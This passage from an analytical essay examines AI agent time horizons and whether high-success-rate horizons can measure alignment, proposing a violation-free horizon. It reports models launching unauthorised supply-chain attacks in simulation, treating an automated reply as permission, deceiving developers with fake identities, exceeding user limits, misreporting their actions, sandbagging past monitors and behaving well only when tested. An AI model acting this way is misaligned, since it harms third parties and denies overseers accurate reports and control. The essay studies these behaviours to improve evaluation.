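METR's 80 percent horizons are for tasks that a program can check. Naam's are much shorter, at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, and come from success rates that the companies published for work their own researchers gave to agents. In September, OpenAI released monthly data for January to July 2026. Google DeepMind later published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. In November, OpenAI extended its series and revised its method.

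OpenAI reports the estimated share of tasks that its agents complete on their own, grouped by the estimated time a human would need. From March to October 2026, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

Two success rates are enough to draw METR's curve. The table uses curves drawn this way for both months, with each task's length approximated by its group's geometric midpoint, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones.

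| Calculated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Gap ratio | 4.0 | 8.1 |

On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. Naam's main criticism, that progress on real work is much slower than the forecasts, depends on the 80 percent horizon. The same company's data would show a much smaller shortfall at 50 percent.

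The calculated 80 percent horizons are very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because both groups of tasks are far longer than 16 minutes. Suppose the October success rate for four- to eight-hour tasks had been 30 percent instead of 35. This worse result on long tasks would have made the curve steeper and more than doubled the 80 percent horizon, to 36 minutes, and the gap ratio would have stayed at 4. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly a coincidence, since he worked from more detailed data and adjusted the result upwards.

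Researchers decide which jobs to give agents, and this can distort the trend. As agents improve, people are likely to trust them with harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers the measured success rate at every length. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use came to $2,400 in October, 62 percent more than in September, and daily use at the 90th percentile more than doubled to $23,000. With growth that fast, the tasks in October may have been quite different from those in March. METR gives successive agents mostly the same tasks, so this problem affects its trend much less.

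The mix of work has a similar effect. OpenAI's agents succeed more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them, and they do even worse at writing code for the systems that run its models. A company that delegated more monitoring and less coding would report a longer 80 percent horizon with the same agents. A single horizon for all research work is therefore hard to interpret unless the mix stays constant.

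Naam answers some of these concerns in advance. He says uncertainty about ambiguous tasks and faulty tools does not change his overall conclusions. He also credits METR and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project with expecting a gap between benchmark times and real ones. OpenAI accepts part of his case. Faisal relates that the company reported in the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Neither point establishes how fast the gap is growing, which Naam considers the more important problem. Faisal gives his estimate that the gap with the forecasts has roughly tripled since June.

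The delay formula also converts Naam's gaps into time. A 33-fold gap between extrapolated benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. Allowing for METR's slower contractors reduces the gap to a factor of about three, or 6 months. These delays apply only if horizons on internal work grow as fast as those on the benchmark. If Naam is right that internal horizons grow much more slowly, the delay has no fixed length.

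### Forecasts of the 80 percent horizon

Naam's benchmark figures for current models are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. Extending this pattern gives an 80 percent horizon of nearly 9 hours for OpenAI's models and about 6 hours for Google's, which are 33 and 41 times the internal figures. An error of five ECI points would double or halve either estimate.

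Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index instead and estimated that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam does not say which success rate this refers to. If it is 50 percent, the two extrapolations are compatible, because dividing 30 to 40 hours by 9 hours gives a gap ratio of about 4. If it is 80 percent, they disagree by about a factor of 4.

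The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one version, horizons grow faster than exponentially, each doubling taking less time than the last, and the 80 percent horizon reaches 4 hours by the end of 2025. When METR reported an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 that August, a commenter in tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against this version and doubted that any model would reach eight times that horizon before the year ended.

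The commenter was right about 2025, when no agent in METR's published results came close to the forecast. But by Naam's reading, the best 80 percent horizon reached about 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early. Part of that increase may come from the change of task suite. A single estimate as uncertain as GPT-5's could not show whether the trend was a steady exponential or something faster.

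In its founding study, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the 50 percent horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic trend, which accelerates towards infinity. The later models that would most strongly test the 80 percent forecast have horizons near or beyond the limits of TH1.1.

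## Testing whether a high-threshold horizon measures alignment

An agent's 80 or 99 percent horizon can grow because the agent has become more skilled, more careful or better at hiding misconduct. A measure of alignment has to separate these causes. It should be able to change while capability stays the same, and it should fall when agents misbehave. An agent with bad aims should not be able to score well just by behaving during the test.

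### Independence from capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a test of whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. The score is the weighted sum of the results that varies most across the models (the first principal component), and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

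Ren and colleagues count a correlation with capability as low only if it is below 40 percent, and two popular tests of alignment with human preferences were well above that. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so MT-Bench would have measured capability about as well as a typical capability benchmark.

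The published 80 percent horizons would probably fail this check. METR's older suite gives 50 and 80 percent horizons for six agents, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.93. This is only a rough guide, because six agents are very few and METR derives both horizons from the same curve. But Naam's comparison with an outside index suggests the same. He could estimate 80 percent horizons for untested models only because the horizon had doubled with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

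Nobody has measured enough 99 percent horizons to repeat the calculation at that level. If all agents shared one slope, their rankings at 50 and 99 percent would be identical, and if each had its own, the rankings would differ mostly because of noise. A list of random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

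A high correlation is not conclusive either, because even a perfect measure of alignment would rise with capability if more capable agents were better aligned. A more direct check would hold capability fixed. A developer could train a copy of an agent to ignore any restriction that slows it down, confirm that the copy has the same skills as the original, and measure both horizons. The copy might well complete more tasks, and if the scoring missed its violations, it would have the longer horizon despite being less aligned.

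Later work on reliability is more favourable to the idea. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that reliability had lagged behind accuracy across 15 models, so reliability can differ from capability. But they could make this comparison because they measured reliability separately from success. A 99 percent horizon combines the two, so it can grow either when an agent becomes more consistent at tasks it can already do or when it learns to do new ones.

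### More capable agents, more violations?

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran three OpenAI models through simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every action, so the tested models could not reach any real system. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of its runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The classifiers that normally block such activity were off. AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

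GPT-6 Astra is also much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest simulated company network, while Sol failed every time. The more capable model therefore had the higher violation rate, and a horizon that counted only successes on such tasks would have ranked Astra first.

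Clearer instructions greatly reduced violations in earlier results included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Some of its violations may therefore come from reading vague limits too generously, though this is less of an excuse for the two runs that broke an explicit limit.

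GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, is a clearer example of task success improving while conduct got worse. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. But it was worse at staying within the limits users had set, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Neither account gives rates, so the size of the change is unknown.

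A horizon can lengthen when an agent gives up less often but commits more violations, even if every violation counts as a failure. Suppose an older agent fails 11 percent of its tasks, giving up on 10 percent and committing violations in 1 percent. A newer agent fails 7 percent, giving up on 4 percent and committing violations in 3 percent. The success rate rises from 89 to 93 percent while the violation rate triples.

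Other evidence goes against the idea that capable agents misbehave more. OpenAI's own tests and a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, both found that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol. The table compares these results with AISI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unauthorised attack in simulation | 6.3 percent | 29.2 percent |
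| OpenAI: tried to get around a blocked command | 5 percent | 0 |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| OpenAI: attacked an off-limits system during a very hard cyber task | 55.4 percent | 0 |
| OpenAI: caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8 percent | 3.4 percent |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated internal coding work | 0.135 percent | 0.063 percent |
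| Apollo Research: falsified data labels in a research task | 36 percent | 0.17 percent |

OpenAI has an interest in good results for its own model, but it built the tests that include blocked commands and warnings after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have trained on them. Most of these tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they produce much higher rates of it than users should expect in ordinary work. The coding result is probably the best guide to everyday use because it comes from more than 54,000 real tasks from OpenAI's staff, replayed with each model.

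AISI's figures for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations show no steady trend either. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with cheating was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, fell to 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and rose again to 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models from Anthropic had lower rates, with Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1 percent. GPT-5.5 cheated in these evaluations but never completed an attack in the supply-chain simulation, so a model's record on one kind of violation is a poor guide to its record on another.

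Violations can thus rise or fall as capability grows, depending on the model and the test. In either case, a success rate cannot replace a violation rate. If each detected violation counts as a failure, a 99 percent threshold excludes agents with a violation rate above 1 percent, but it does not distinguish between agents below that rate. In OpenAI's coding simulation, the rate of serious flags fell by more than half from Sol to Astra, but the drop was only 0.07 percentage points, far too small to affect a 99 percent horizon.

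### An agent that behaves well only when watched

A misaligned agent may have good reason to do its assigned work well. If developers give more freedom to agents with long 99 percent horizons, an agent that wants freedom for its own purposes would do best to complete its test tasks honestly and wait until it has that freedom. Its horizon would accurately measure its skill but would not help predict its later conduct.

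Suppose such an agent recognises a share *a* of its test runs and behaves well in those. In every other run, including real work, it commits violations at a rate *v*. The evaluator will measure a rate of

(1 − *a*)*v*.

The true rate is twice the measured one if the agent recognises half its tests, and 100 times the measured one if it recognises 99 percent. More tests of the same kind make the measurement more precise but do not remove this error.

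Models' reasoning already includes remarks that they may be in a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 50.6 percent of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the share was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its evaluation, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

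OpenAI tried to account for evaluation awareness in its coding simulation, where the tasks look more like real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of runs, and Sol's in 2.8 percent. After OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only awareness that a model puts into words. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so without being detected by the monitors designed to catch this.

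Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the 29.2 percent rate overstates how badly it behaves elsewhere. AISI could not determine whether this was the case, but noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation with open internet access in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

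A high-threshold horizon therefore fails this test, as does any other score based only on behaviour in tasks that an agent can recognise as tests. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using tasks that are hard to tell from real ones. In OpenAI's coding simulation, a language model had to choose which of two runs was the original and which was a simulation of Astra at work. It chose wrongly 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

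### The case for counting ordinary failures

People want an agent to read its instructions, check its work and stop when a task is beyond its ability, as well as to avoid the misconduct that these objections assume matters most for alignment. An agent that knows how to test its script but doesn't has failed to do what its principal asked, even if it has no hidden aim. Much of this carelessness causes runs to fail, which greatly shortens a 99 percent horizon.

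OpenAI's description of misaligned behaviour in coding supports this view. OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. In the simulation, neither model had any cases in the most serious category, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. If misalignment usually looks like this, getting an agent to follow its instructions 99 times in 100 solves a large part of the problem.

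Whether the same will hold for more advanced agents depends on how they fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out by giving models the same task many times. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it might be pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, it is more like a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The study divides a model's error into two parts,

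error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 for a model whose answers are right on average but scattered.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would behave in risky situations, such as facing disconnection. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

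When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but substantially more incoherent, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain the pattern. On easy questions, the errors of Qwen3 models became more coherent as model size increased. On the hardest questions, they stayed equally incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, but an agent cannot average over attempts when its actions are irreversible.

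Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, reliability on long tasks should be central to alignment, and a high-threshold horizon measures something close to it.

Their measure does not separate accidents from wrong goals as cleanly as this conclusion needs, however. For tasks scored pass or fail, the definition reduces to

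error-incoherence = *p*(1 − ρ),

where *p* is the average success rate and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. In the simplified GPT-5 example, where the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, this gives 0.5 × 0.33, or about 17 percent. The other 83 percent of the error counts as bias. Yet most of it comes from tasks that are presumably beyond the agent's skill, which has nothing to do with wanting the wrong thing.

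The measure can also make deliberate misconduct look incoherent. Suppose an agent should never launch an unauthorised attack but does so in 29.2 percent of runs, at the same rate in every scenario. Its error-incoherence is then 71 percent. If it attacked in only 1 percent of runs, the figure would be 99 percent. But Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations included creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. An agent that does this in one run out of a hundred is still pursuing a goal in that run.

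Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if training rewards the wrong thing. They believe the training objectives behind their own results matched what people wanted, at least on the tasks they tested, so those results may not cover such failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden code for extracting information about METR's tests looks more like that kind of failure than an accident. The study also used models from 2025 and did not test long work with open-ended goals.

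### What the reliability researchers measure

Rabanser and colleagues avoid forcing all failures into one number. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds after small changes, such as a reworded instruction, a renamed data field or a tool that times out.
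- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, so that users know when to check its work.
- Safety is how often it breaks a constraint, and how bad the consequences are.

None of these is the same as success. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.36. An agent that always solves the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth scores 1, as does an agent that fails every task.

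A high-threshold horizon measures some of this. To reach 99 percent, an agent needs to be capable and consistent, and also robust if the tasks are varied enough. But the horizon hardly measures predictability. Over 1,000 jobs, an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time but never reports a problem leaves its user with about 50 hidden failures. An agent that succeeds only 80 percent of the time but reports every failure has a shorter horizon and leaves no hidden failures. For unattended work, the second agent may well be easier to trust.

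The study leaves safety out of the overall reliability score, unlike the other three parts, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still get an excellent average. The study also leaves out value alignment and deliberate attacks on the agent, so even a perfect score on all four parts would not establish what an agent is trying to do.

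Compliance, one of the two safety measures, is the share of tasks in which a language model judge finds no violation of a list of constraints. The list might forbid destructive operations or exposing personal data. The violation column of a scoring sheet records the same information, which can be used to calculate a horizon if the sheet also includes how long each task takes a human.

### Building a violation-free horizon

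Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 unrelated tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Agent A succeeds 990 times but commits a violation in 20 runs. Agent B succeeds 800 times and commits no violations. If we count only success, A ranks well above B, at 99 percent against 80 percent.

The violation-free horizon depends only on the violations. Assume for simplicity that each agent has a constant hazard, so its risk of a first violation is the same in every hour of human time. If a share *s* of runs on tasks of length *L* has no violation, the length at which the share falls to *q* is

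*t* = *L* × ln(*q*)/ln(*s*).

For A, *s* is 0.98, so its 99 percent horizon is 0.01005 divided by 0.02020, or about half an hour. For B, the observed share is 1, so the formula gives no finite horizon. But 1,000 runs without a violation imply, with 95 percent confidence, that B's violation rate is below 0.3 percent, which puts its horizon at 3.3 hours or more.

| Required chance of no violation | Agent A | Agent B |
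|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2.5 hours | At least 17 hours |
| 99 percent | 30 minutes | At least 3.3 hours |
| 99.9 percent | 3 minutes | At least 20 minutes |

A's figures are best estimates, while B's are cautious lower limits. An equally cautious lower limit for A's 99 percent figure would be about 20 minutes. The results also depend on the assumption of a constant hazard, because the tests covered only one-hour tasks. With the falling hazard used earlier (a Weibull shape of 0.6), A's horizon would be 19 minutes and B's at least 7.5 hours. With a rising hazard (a shape of 2), A's would be 42 minutes and B's at least 1 hour 50 minutes. B's horizon is longer in each case, but an evaluator who wants to claim a three-hour horizon should test three-hour tasks.

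A can be the better choice for some jobs even though B has a longer violation-free horizon. If an ordinary failure wastes 2.5 hours, B's 200 failures waste 500 hours and A's 10 waste 25. A's 20 violations cancel that advantage if each wastes about 24 hours. A user might sensibly choose A when the agent can do little damage, but should choose B when it has access to customer records. An agent that refuses every job would have a perfect violation-free horizon, so an evaluator should always report the violation-free horizon next to the success horizon.

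Measuring violations requires a more careful choice of tasks than measuring success does. Many violations seem to happen when an agent is stuck. Two of OpenAI's tests begin just after the agent has hit a barrier, another uses the hardest cybersecurity problems available, and AISI's simulations begin after earlier attempts have failed. An agent that finds its tasks easy has little reason to break a rule. The suite should therefore include tasks that the agent cannot complete, even though they would add little to an estimate of its 99 percent success horizon.

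The violation-free horizon may also depend on capability. A more skilled agent gets stuck less often on the same tasks, so its horizon might grow without any change in how it treats restrictions. An evaluator could check this by comparing agents on tasks that are equally hard for each of them, such as tasks where each succeeds about half the time. The available violation rates do not follow capability closely. The rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra in AISI's simulations, but fell from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's tests.

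The wording of the limits can matter as much as the choice of agent. In AISI's earlier results, ruling out the internet more explicitly reduced Astra's violation rate from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. If the runs were all the same length and the hazard were constant, this change would make the violation-free horizon about 32 times longer. Evaluators therefore have to publish their instructions, and should test both careful instructions and the vague ones that real users write.

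### What the violation-free horizon misses

The measured horizon reflects only the violations that reviewers notice. If they catch half, A really committed about 40, and its 99 percent horizon is 15 minutes instead of 30. At the same detection rate, B's guaranteed horizon falls from 3.3 hours to 1 hour 40 minutes, and if reviewers catch only one violation in ten, it falls to 20 minutes. Evaluators can estimate the detection rate by planting known violations in a sample of transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find. This method works best for the kinds of violation that evaluators think to plant.

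A horizon that counts every violation equally hides how severe the violations are. In OpenAI's coding simulation, about 13.6 percent of Astra's tasks were flagged for a minor problem, such as overstating its success, and 0.063 percent for a serious one, such as deleting stored data without asking. If all the tasks were equally long and the hazard were constant, the 99 percent horizon would be about a fifteenth of a task for minor violations and 16 tasks for serious ones. Separate horizons for each level of severity would show this difference.

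Combining them with weights would hide the difference again. The reliability study weights low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity violations at 1, then multiplies the average weight by the violation rate. An agent with serious violations in 2 percent of its runs therefore gets the same safety score as one with minor violations in 8 percent, though few people who handle medical records would consider the two equally safe.

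The violation-free horizon is no more reliable than the success horizon when an agent behaves differently under test. Reviewing a random sample of the agent's real work would partly check for this. If an agent commits violations in 0.1 percent of test runs but 1 percent of similar real ones, its 99 percent horizon in real use is a tenth of the measured one. The comparison would not expose an agent that also hides its violations from reviewers, or one that is still waiting for a better opportunity to commit them.
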